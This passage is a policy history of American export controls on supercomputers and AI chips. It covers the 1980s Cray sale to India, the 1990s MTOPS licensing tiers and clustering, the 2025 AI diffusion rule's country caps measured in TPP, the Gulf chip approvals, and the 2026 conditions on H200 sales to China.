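These percentages measure exposed servers, not attacks. An attacker also had to get between the user and the server, and FREAK required a browser with the bug. The export rules were not the only cause, because software developers and server operators could have removed the weak options after 2000 but kept them, mostly so that old programs would still work. But without the rules, nobody would have had much reason to build a deliberately weakened mode into the protocol.

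## Supercomputers licensed by speed and by user

The United States also put a performance ceiling on exported computers. Buyers could not copy a supercomputer as they could a program, and in the 1980s these machines were few and large enough that American officials could hope to supervise each one. By the mid-1990s many smaller machines offered similar power. Officials then let exporters sell computers without a licence below speed limits that depended on the buyer's country and on whether the buyer was civilian or military.

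### The Cray at the Delhi weather centre

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1986 that the machine could produce an accurate ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers needed more than 150 hours. The supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974.

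India first asked for a Cray XMP-24, which had two processors. Washington refused, but in October 1987 it approved the sale of a single-processor XMP-14 for $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. In a written answer titled *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (Rajya Sabha, 1987), an Indian minister told parliament that the larger model was "not considered releasable" but that both models used identical processors. The ceiling therefore limited how much computing India could do, but it did not keep the processor technology out of the country.

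The computer went into service in March 1989 under strict conditions. Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, say it remained under direct American security until 1994. By the late 1990s, American regulations listed up to 36 conditions that officials could attach to a computer licence, according to the House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, part of a 1999 investigation of technology transfers to China. For example, a licence could require daily inspection of the usage logs and a site audit by an independent consultant every three months.

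Supervision in Delhi apparently stopped at least one attempt at military use. In May 1992 the Times of India complained that the weather centre had turned away engineers who wanted to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) reported that Cray officials cited the story as proof that the safeguards worked. Cray had a commercial interest in saying so, but the newspaper was protesting against American highhandedness and had no reason to exaggerate how well the safeguards worked. Still, the story shows only that the centre refused an open request, and a disguised one would have been harder to catch.

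### Whether refusals led to India's own supercomputers

India also agreed to buy a $10 million Cray for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American agencies argued for two years about how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and in December 1992 India gave up on the purchase. Cray had already built the machine and could not find another buyer, because the technology was 11 years old. By then India was making its own supercomputers, and Cray's director of trade affairs complained that the US government had "essentially created competition".

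According to *Supercomputing in India*, by the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), India set up the centre in 1988 because the United States had denied it a supercomputer for weather forecasting. The centre delivered its first machine, the Param 8000, in July 1991.

The dates do not fit this story well. Washington had approved the export of a weather computer five months before C-DAC began, and the centre delivered its Param computer 17 months before the Bangalore sale collapsed. India's National Aeronautical Laboratory had built a parallel computer, which divides a task among many processors, by 1986. Three other Indian organisations were working on supercomputers when C-DAC began, according to a feature in Frontline.

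The best evidence for the claim comes from one of those other projects, the Light Combat Aircraft. Venkataraman (1996), in *Parallel Computers*, recalls the defence minister's scientific adviser telling him in March 1987 that India needed a supercomputer to design the aircraft, that the Cray was "not available to us" and that the only alternative was to build one. Venkataraman moved from the atomic energy department to a new defence laboratory to build it. This is one man's recollection nine years later, but it is plausible. The later sale to the weather centre did not help the aircraft's designers, because its conditions barred them from using the machine.

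The refusals gave India a motive, but cheap microprocessors, many of them from American companies, made the projects possible. Venkataraman's team used Motorola chips. It also designed a companion chip three times as fast as Motorola's, but a foreign factory had to make it, and the delays left it obsolete.

The quality of the Indian machines is hard to judge. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy, and that a Param cost $350,000. But an engineer who had left C-DAC for Cray's parent company said that the Param gave inexact results on a weather program. C-DAC's director replied that the program was written for a Cray and that the Param had met the benchmarks. Both men had products to defend, so the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre's choice is better evidence. The centre had built its own parallel computers but still wanted a Cray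 in 1996, because it would have had to modify its own machines for some high-speed work.

### Four tiers and two thresholds

American rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The rating was calculated from a computer's design and measured its processors' maximum speed, not how fast it ran a particular program. Until February 1994 the rules defined a supercomputer as any machine rated at 195 MTOPS or more. By 1998 a personal computer with a Pentium II chip could reach 408 MTOPS.

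In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers, based on their weapons programmes, their own export controls, their relations with the United States and other factors. The General Accounting Office's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998), a study by Congress's auditors, gives the thresholds:

| Tier | Countries | Civilian buyer | Military or weapons-related buyer |
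|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and Western Europe | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Brazil and Poland | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS | Licence from 2,000 MTOPS |
| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Near-total ban | Near-total ban |

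An exporter could send a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Chinese bank without a licence but needed one to send the same machine to a Chinese missile institute. The exporter had to work out which kind of buyer it had. This was difficult because many Chinese state companies had close ties to the army, and some of the relevant information was available only to the US government.

The change also made violations harder to prove. Previously, a company broke the rules if it shipped a supercomputer anywhere but Japan without a licence. Afterwards, the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was involved in military or weapons work.

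Officials based the thresholds largely on a 1995 Stanford University study. It concluded that the United States could no longer control computers below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, and that this level would rise to 7,000 by 1997. The General Accounting Office (GAO) found no empirical evidence behind these figures. Officials also could not explain why they had set the military threshold at 2,000 MTOPS if computers twice as fast were already uncontrollable.

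The thresholds depended more on which computers officials thought they could still control than on what a buyer could do with them. The House Select Committee lists 192 Defense Department computing applications, 85 of which ran on computers below 7,000 MTOPS. The Energy Department also thought that machines between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS could help India and Pakistan use data from their 1998 nuclear tests.

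Computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, while exports of high-performance computers rose from about 300 machines to 3,330. Most went to allies, but exporters also sent China 23 computers without a licence in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and gave notice of another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. Only part of the growth was due to the new rules, since computers were also getting faster and cheaper.

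Supervision also decreased, because computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a security plan. American officials had opposed one sale to Israel because the site was secret and they could not enter it. After the change, they could approve the sale without access to the site, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

### Sales to weapons laboratories

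An IBM subsidiary illegally sold 17 computers to Arzamas-16, the Russian laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed their hydrogen bomb. The US government had already refused several requests to export computers to Russia for nuclear work. In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations and was fined the maximum of $500,000 for each, or $8.5 million in total.

The United States initially demanded the computers back. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre, which opened in October 1999 in the same town as the laboratory (McLoughlin and Fergusson, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, 2006). Russia kept the machines, although the American company was penalised for the violation. In 1999 American investigators were also still examining sales by Silicon Graphics to a second Russian weapons laboratory,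 Chelyabinsk-70.

Washington had more success in China. In December 1996 a Hong Kong reseller for Sun Microsystems sold a computer to an institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Before delivery, the computer was resold to an institute in Changsha, which received it in March 1997. The reseller described the new buyer as an educational institute, but it was a weapons research facility run by the Chinese army, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.

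China's trade ministry first denied that the institute had military ties. It later said that the institute did not exist, that the real buyer was a company with military ties, and that the statements about the computer's use were fictitious. The ministry refused to help recover the computer, but the computer was back in the United States by November 1997, after an American enforcement official gave Sun information about the institute.

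Fines for other illegal sales to China varied widely. New World Transtechnology, a Texas company, paid a criminal fine of $10,000 after exporting computers to a nuclear equipment factory. Digital Creations, a New Jersey company, received a criminal fine of $800,000 for its computer exports.

### Notice before export and checks after delivery

In November 1997 Congress returned to the government some of the responsibility it thought the administration had wrongly given to exporters. Under the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a licence. Commerce also had to carry out a post-shipment check on every such computer.

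From February 1998 to March 1999 exporters gave notice of 938 sales that they believed were to civilians. The agencies let 828 go ahead without a licence but required applications for 101, mostly because they suspected military or weapons work, according to GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999). In nine cases the buyer had already received American computers without a licence. The agencies evidently spotted some risky buyers that exporters had missed or ignored.

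The notice system still had gaps. A 1998 Defense Department study found that officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information about it. A buyer could also order a computer just below the licensing threshold and upgrade it later with processors too slow to require notice.

The post-shipment checks covered far fewer machines than the law required. Exporters shipped 390 computers to tier 3 countries in fiscal year 1998. When GAO reported, Commerce had completed checks on 104 of them, or 27 per cent. All 104 results were favourable, meaning that an official had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. But another check, still incomplete, had found that two computers might have been diverted to a military user.

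The perfect score is misleading because an uneventful visit can be closed quickly, while a suspicious one leads to an investigation and stays out of the completed total. The checks also left out 286 computers, nearly two-thirds of which had gone to China, the country that worried Congress most.

China had refused visits to check on exported computers until June 1998, and the agreement it then accepted gave it almost complete control over them. According to GAO's *Challenges and Changes for Controls on Computer Exports* (2000), China treated American requests for checks as non-binding. A Chinese ministry would carry out any check, American officials could attend only by invitation, and the check had to take place within six months of the computer's arrival. The agreement did not cover earlier shipments, and 82 computers shipped after it could not be checked because their exports did not meet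 its terms.

The Clinton administration argued that it would waste resources to visit every computer regardless of the buyer's business or how often officials had visited before. By January 2002 about 700 machines were awaiting visits, some of them too slow to remain under export controls. A Commerce official testified that China had denied access to advanced computers with potential military uses.

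As with the British computers at Serpukhov, a visit could confirm where a machine was but not what it was used for. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that users could easily conceal how a computer was used, and that the officials making the visits had no computer training. Experts could have examined the computer's internal data, but this would have been costly and intrusive.

Licences for faster machines could require more, including inspections at short notice and remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials admitted in 1998 that they did neither. They might have reviewed usage logs in the past but no longer did, and they considered monitoring the exporter's responsibility. Unlike the person the engineers in Delhi had met at the computer centre, a visitor who came once, months after delivery, could not turn users away.

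Knowing where a computer was did not show who was using it over a network. The "deemed export" rule already covered foreign nationals who used controlled American computers remotely, but Commerce officials could not recall receiving an application for such use from the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which had many foreign visitors. The House Select Committee found that the laboratories did not rate their computers in MTOPS.

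### Clusters and rising thresholds

Buyers could also exceed the ceiling by clustering, which means linking ordinary computers to work on one problem. No single machine in the cluster had to be fast enough to require a licence. Eighteen of the 408-MTOPS personal computers of 1998 had a combined nominal speed of 7,344 MTOPS, above the 7,000-MTOPS civilian threshold.

In practice, a cluster loses some of that power because its computers have to exchange results, and parts of a calculation may have to wait for others to finish. If a twentieth of the work cannot be divided, 100 processors will finish it only about 17 times as fast as one, even without communication delays. Clusters therefore work best on problems with many independent parts, such as searching for an encryption key.

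A 1995 assessment by the Institute for Defense Analyses, described by the House Select Committee, predicted that by 1996 users could link computers with a combined rating of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS into a cluster. On a limited set of problems, the cluster would match a single computer rated at 20,000 MTOPS, losing half to three-quarters of its theoretical power. Getting the cluster to work would take six months to a year. The estimate is best treated as informed opinion, because the institute kept none of the documents behind it.

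By 2000 clustering was much more common. In *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), GAO reported that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The licensing threshold for China, Russia and India was then 28,000 MTOPS. One Indian research centre already had a cluster, and officials at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, said the expertise to build one was available worldwide. GAO concluded that controls on individual machines could not keep countries of concern from obtaining high-performance computing.

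MTOPS had also become a poor guide to the power of a single computer. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate, the number of steps it takes each second. A processor with a high clock rate sits idle if data reaches it slowly, but MTOPS did not count the time needed to fetch data from memory and move it between components. Government, industry and academic experts who met in 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. The rules could therefore treat equally useful computers differently.

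Meanwhile, the administration kept raising the thresholds for tier 3 countries:

| Announced | Civilian buyer, MTOPS | Military buyer, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

In just over six years, the licensing threshold rose 27-fold for civilian buyers and 95-fold for military buyers. From August 2000 the rules no longer set a lower speed limit for military buyers than for civilian ones, although officials could still block sales to weapons programmes at any speed.

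These increases followed the computer market. In August 2000, for example, officials expected computers with eight processors and a rating of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the threshold at 28,000. According to an official explanation published by BIS, the policy needed to "remain effective for at least six months". By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and many of these would have needed a licence for export to a Chinese civilian buyer under the 1996 rules.

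The administration said much less about the military consequences. The law required the president to assess every significant military use that a higher threshold would permit. GAO counted 172 known military applications that ran on computers up to the new 28,000-MTOPS limit, but the president's report covered only 22. The report also omitted the fact that clusters had already passed that limit.

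Congress kept the notice and inspection rules in May 2003, when the House rejected their repeal by 217 votes to 207. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, replaced MTOPS with a measure based on 64-bit calculations. The new measure was better suited to scientific computing but still rated computers by their theoretical speed.

### What the controls still cost buyers

GAO called the system ineffective because it could not prevent countries from obtaining powerful computers. The case for the controls is stronger if their purpose was to delay access to those computers and make it more expensive.

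Buyers of large single machines had few alternatives in the 1990s. GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998) found that American companies dominated sales abroad. Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls, and only one German company reported sales of computers above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries. American companies told GAO that they had lost no sales there to foreign competitors. This is hard to reconcile with Cray's earlier complaint about India, unless the Indian machines were too weak to compete or the companies counted only foreign vendors that exported.

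Computers made in the tier 3 countries were also slower and less common. American officials believed that India's Param ran at about 2,000 MTOPS, although India did not let them test it. China had announced a 13,000-MTOPS machine, but they could not confirm this. Russia had reportedly never built one faster than 2,000 MTOPS. The Chinese and Indian machines both relied on American technology.

Clusters did not fully close the gap either. The Los Alamos officials stressed that a cluster was harder to run than to build. Its operators had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move data between computers, networks and storage, and without a vendor's software they had to do this by hand. China's software for high-performance computers also lagged further behind the rest of the world than its hardware did.

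Gary Milhollin, a campaigner for stricter nuclear export controls, made a similar argument about India in 1993. He said that India's need to develop its own supercomputer vindicated the American policy, and that a country's ability to make a weaker tool was no reason to sell it a stronger one. The refusals forced India to spend money and engineers on several separate projects. They also left it with people who knew how to build parallel computers, a skill that became more valuable as clusters improved.

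The military effect of the delay depended on what a buyer needed to calculate. American scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, and a 958-MTOPS Cray was enough to design the F-22 fighter. A buyer with a slower computer could often run a program for longer or accept less detail. But a full three-dimensional simulation of a nuclear explosion required at least a million MTOPS, far more than the clusters available in 2000 could provide. The controls could have mattered most for work between these extremes, for example by slowing weapons designers who needed to run many simulations at a lower level of detail.

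Nobody established how large that difference was. In 1998 the Stanford researchers asked American security agencies which countries could use powerful computers for which military purposes, but received few answers. Without that information, officials could not estimate how long the controls had delayed a particular weapon, even though they could count the machines they had licensed.

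## Country caps on AI chips in the 2025 diffusion rule

In the 1990s engineers built clusters partly to get around the limits of single machines. AI developers now routinely link thousands of chips, so a ceiling on each chip's performance mainly makes them buy more chips. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule, which instead limited the total computing power most countries could import.

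The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of it. The rule is therefore evidence of how officials designed a cumulative cap and how companies and governments reacted, but not of what the cap would have achieved.

### Why BIS counted computing power

The rule measured computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by bit length roughly offsets this difference. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS wrote the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so the result is the same. If a chip's results differ between bit lengths,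 the highest one counts.

BIS had used a measure similar to total processing performance (TPP) since October 2022 to set a performance ceiling on chips for China. The 2022 rule restricted chips that exceeded both a processing threshold of 4,800 and a threshold for how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia kept the full processing power of its restricted A100 but slowed the connections, and sold the result as the A800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and added a test of processing power per area of silicon. Nvidia then released a graphics card, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700. It also designed the H20, an AI chip with a TPP of only 2,368 but more memory than the H100.

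Chinese companies could buy as many of these chips as Nvidia would sell them. A cap on total TPP limits such purchases. Unlike a unit quota, it gives buyers no reason to favour the most powerful models, because two chips with a TPP of 8,000 count the same as one with 16,000.

But like the MTOPS ratings of the 1990s, TPP leaves out memory and the time a processor spends waiting for data. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but about three-quarters more memory, and it reads that memory faster. A country close to its cap could have ordered H200s instead of H100s and got better machines without using more of its allowance.

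### Limits for countries and limits for companies

The rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Licence exceptions removed most of the burden for friendly countries.

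BIS sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could import chips almost freely. Officials would presume that licences for China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes should be denied. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, noted that the same presumption applied to companies headquartered in those countries or with a parent company there, wherever the chips were going. The middle group contained all other countries, more than 120 in total, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

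Each middle-group country, including India and Malta, had the same default cap of 790 million TPP. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) describes this as a cumulative maximum for 2025 through 2027, which BIS could raise to as much as double for governments that committed to protecting the chips. Every licence application had to state the TPP of the order. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country, counting exports from 1 January 2025, so chips already there did not use up the allowance.

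Companies that ran data centres could avoid the country cap if BIS approved them as "validated end users". Companies from allied countries could apply for the universal form of this approval, one of two kinds, which let them build in many countries without separate licences. Each company with universal approval had to keep at least three-quarters of its AI computing power in allied countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States.

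A company from any country outside the embargoed group could apply for a national approval, which covered data centres in one country and had its own limit on total processing performance (TPP). The Biden administration put this limit at the equivalent of 320,000 advanced chips over two years, more than six times a country's default cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company whose licensed chips at first count against its host country's cap, but which gets a separate allocation and no longer needs individual licences once it is approved.

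In return, approved companies had to meet FedRAMP High, the American government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. They also had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and AI-specific cybersecurity. If different firms owned the chips, guarded the building and controlled access to the computers, the chip owner had to apply and might need written assurances from the others.

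The low country cap therefore served partly to make these security conditions attractive. A large data-centre company in Brazil or the UAE could either compete for a share of its country's 790 million TPP or accept the conditions and get far more.

### The limits in chips

A country's cap of 790 million in total processing performance (TPP) equals about 49,900 H100 chips. The rule also let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these chips did not count against the country's cap.

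Newer chips have a higher TPP, so the same limits allow fewer of them. Nvidia's published figures for the B200 and GB300, two later chips, give the following results:

| Chip | TPP per chip | Default country cap | Doubled cap | Exempt per buyer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 49,900 | 99,800 | 1,700 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 21,900 | 43,900 | 750 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 13,200 | 26,300 | 450 |

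Each row represents the same total TPP, but the amount of useful work the chips can do differs between rows. The GB300's rating is based on its speed with 4-bit numbers, 15,000 trillion operations a second. With 8-bit numbers, which developers use more often for training, it performs about 5,000 trillion. That is two and a half times as many as an H100, but each GB300 would have used up nearly four times as much of the cap. A country that filled its cap with GB300s would therefore have had about a third less 8-bit computing power than one that filled it with H100s. However, it would have had fewer chips to connect and used less electricity for the same work.

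A fixed cap also gets tighter relative to what uncapped countries own. The allied countries could buy each new generation of chips without limit, while a middle-group country had the same 790 million TPP for three years. BIS declined to set figures for later years, citing changes in security needs, the AI industry and world politics.

Under the exemption, a buyer that took the maximum in all three years would have received 80.7 million TPP. Ten such buyers would have received 807 million, more than the country's entire cap, without a licence and without reducing the amount available to anyone else. Thirty buyers taking the maximum would have exceeded the cap in a single year.

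These totals would have been harmless if the buyers were ten separate universities, but not if one organisation was behind all ten, as with the split orders for Soviet heavy water in 1985. Because the allowance ran by calendar year, a buyer could also have bought two years' worth within weeks, as is possible under the present heavy water threshold.

To catch split orders, BIS would have needed to know who controlled each buyer and what that buyer had bought from every supplier. A lower exemption would have made splitting orders more work, but it would also have required more hospitals, universities and small firms to apply for licences.

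### What the caps were for

Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* says the rule aims to limit adversaries' access to what they need to build advanced AI and to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds a commercial aim, that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to set the export and security terms for the whole AI market.

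The caps were better suited to limiting how many chips could be concentrated in one place than to limiting the number in the world. Together, 120 default caps would have allowed about six million H100s, so they would hardly have limited the worldwide total. But when BIS issued the rule, the American company xAI already had a cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis, twice the default cap for a country.

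A middle-group country could still have trained a very large model. Suppose one company obtained the full 49,900 H100s, put them in one cluster and ran them on 16-bit numbers at 40 per cent of their nominal speed, which is realistic for a large training run. The cluster would perform about 2 × 10^19 operations a second. In roughly two months it would reach 10^26 operations, the threshold at which the rule began to control a model's weights. The 1,700 H100s allowed in a single exempt purchase would have needed nearly five years. The cap would therefore have let a country train the kind of model BIS considered sensitive in 2025, though it would have kept the country's clusters well behind the largest American ones.

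Smugglers were already moving chips to China through third countries. The country cap limited how many licensed chips could be diverted from each country, but it did not make any given chip harder to smuggle. The difficulty of smuggling depended on the security conditions for approved companies, and smugglers would have had good reason to avoid those companies and use the exemption.

### The objections

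American chip companies feared losing markets. Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, testified that the company was "happy" to see the rule go and wanted simple rules that would encourage allies to adopt its technology, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favoured "winning diffusion instead of stopping diffusion", though with some guardrails.

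Supporters could reply that Nvidia was selling every advanced chip it could get made. A chip that the cap kept out of India would have gone to a buyer in Texas or Japan, so the company would have lost little revenue. This argument is persuasive for 2025 but less so for later years, when supply might catch up with demand. Customers who learn to use another company's chips and software also have less reason to come back. The German company Brokat had similarly used American encryption limits to win bank customers.

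Critics also warned that capped countries would turn to Chinese chips. Gayed (2026) wrote in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, a December investment newsletter that recommended Nvidia's shares, that the rule had driven allied governments to negotiate with suppliers outside the United States. Those negotiations don't show that the governments bought any chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who led BIS under the Trump administration, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them inside China. Foreign availability was therefore low when the caps were due to begin. But three years of caps would have given foreign governments a reason to help Chinese suppliers expand, and nobody can say how much those suppliers would have grown.

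The third complaint was about paperwork. BIS itself, under new leadership, called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", while the Biden White House had said it streamlined licensing for both large and small orders. Both descriptions were partly right. A university that wanted 200 chips would not have needed a licence. But a company selling 5,000 chips to a firm in Thailand would have had to find out where the buyer's parent company was based, whether the buyer had BIS's approval and how much of Thailand's cap was left. BIS would have had to track what was left of the cap for each of more than 120 countries. As with CoCom's global quotas, sellers would also have had a reason to rush orders through before a cap ran out.

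Foreign governments objected to the groups BIS had put them in. Ten members of the European Union were in the allied group and 17 were in the middle group, although goods move freely within the EU. The European Commission complained publicly on the day the rule came out. A government could get its cap doubled by signing an agreement, but this offered little to a country that already considered itself an ally.

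### Withdrawal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The rule had taken effect in January, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some security requirements.

The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditors, found that the department had stopped enforcing the rule but not repealed it, and that the announcement was a rule that the department had to submit to Congress. BIS formally removed the country caps, the small-order exemption and the approval scheme for data centres on 19 November 2026.

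In the meantime BIS enforced its licence requirement only for exports to certain groups of countries and to companies based in embargoed ones. Exporters could therefore send AI chips to much of the former middle group without a licence or a cap. The November 2026 rule partly reversed this. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. American companies can still send chips to their own operations there, but the exporter must report the shipments. The new rule sets no cap for these countries.

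### Negotiated limits for Gulf buyers

The Gulf states were among the countries where BIS kept enforcing the licence requirement. That let the US government negotiate with each of them over amounts and conditions, starting with agreements that President Trump reached on a visit in May 2025.

The first large approvals came on 19 November 2025, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor, but did not list the requirements.

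At 60,000 TPP each, 35,000 GB300s come to 2.1 billion TPP. That is 2.7 times the diffusion rule's default cap for a whole country and a third more than the doubled cap, but less than half of what the rule would have allowed a company with a national approval. The approvals were therefore not clearly more generous than the old system. On the day of the announcement, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US authorises export of advanced semiconductors to companies in Saudi, UAE* (2025), which valued each 35,000-chip approval at about $1 billion.

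In July 2026 BIS went further for the UAE by letting a list of approved users receive advanced chips without a licence. The list covers the UAE government, two Emirati AI companies and certain American AI companies, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Other buyers in the country still need a licence. The published explanation mentions no limit on the number of chips.

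Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) names the two Emirati companies as G42 and Core42, and says the government's approval covers the defence ministry and armed forces but not state-owned corporations. Unlike in the computer sale to Serpukhov, the armed forces are an approved customer, although BIS's separate restrictions on dangerous uses and users still apply.

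One condition is that G42 and Core42 must apply to BIS to keep their approved status if they have not become American companies by 6 April 2027. The UAE also reaffirmed a promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, considered it unclear what the United States had got in return for relaxing the controls so much. Investment promises may benefit the American economy, but they do not show where a chip is or who is using it.

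The United States returned to a quantity ceiling in its deal with Qatar, announced on 23 November 2026. It will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The conditions cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities. Two-thirds of the ceiling is reserved for the American operators, which Washington can prosecute at home if they break the terms.

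The Qatari ceiling is set in chips rather than TPP, and the announcement does not define an advanced chip. 300,000 H100s would total 4.7 billion TPP, six times the diffusion rule's default cap, while the same number of GB300s would total 18 billion, nearly 23 times the cap. The total computing power Qatar can buy will therefore probably rise as Nvidia releases more powerful chips, unless the individual licences also restrict performance.

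## Volume limits and conditions on H200 sales to China

American officials tied the quantity ceiling for China to sales in the United States, whereas they negotiated numbers for the Gulf states buyer by buyer. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. A rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to a long list of end-use conditions. By November 2026 few of the licensed chips had reached mainland China, mostly because the Chinese government had kept them out.

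### Two thresholds and a share of American sales

To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth", the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is just within both limits, at about 20,900 and 6,000, and Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the H200 and the MI325X as examples of qualifying chips, so officials appear to have set the thresholds to fit chips they had already decided to release.

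The volume limit applies to each product separately. The exporter adds up the TPP of all chips of that model that American customers have received for use in the United States, from the first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. The total TPP of that model's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of this sum. Since every chip of a model has the same TPP, at most one chip may go to China or Macau for every two that American customers have received for use in the United States. A chip designed only for China, like Nvidia's A800, would have no American sales and therefore a ceiling of zero.

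The new policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still refuse by default re-exports from other countries and exports to Chinese companies' data centres outside China and Macau.

Exceeding the 50 per cent limit is also not illegal in itself. If an exporter cannot certify that it is within the limit, its licence application again faces a presumption of denial, but officials can still approve it. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), therefore describes the rule as a statement of current policy that the administration can change or exceed whenever it likes.

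### What exporters must certify

Exporters must also give BIS the following assurances and information:

| Subject | What the exporter must certify or supply |
|---|---|
| American supply | Sales to China will not delay any American order for advanced chips or take factory capacity from chips for American users |
| Military use | The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no restricted party will get remote access |
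| Customer screening | A description of how the buyer will check its own customers |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places |
| Trained models | Cloud providers and their users will not pass on model weights to undisclosed users without permission from BIS |
| Physical security | A description of how the buyer will protect the chips |
| Testing | An independent American laboratory will check every shipment in the United States before export |

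The laboratory, which must have no financial interest in the sale, confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the licence application states. It may test a sample from each batch. The testing protects the performance ceiling but does not affect who uses the chips.

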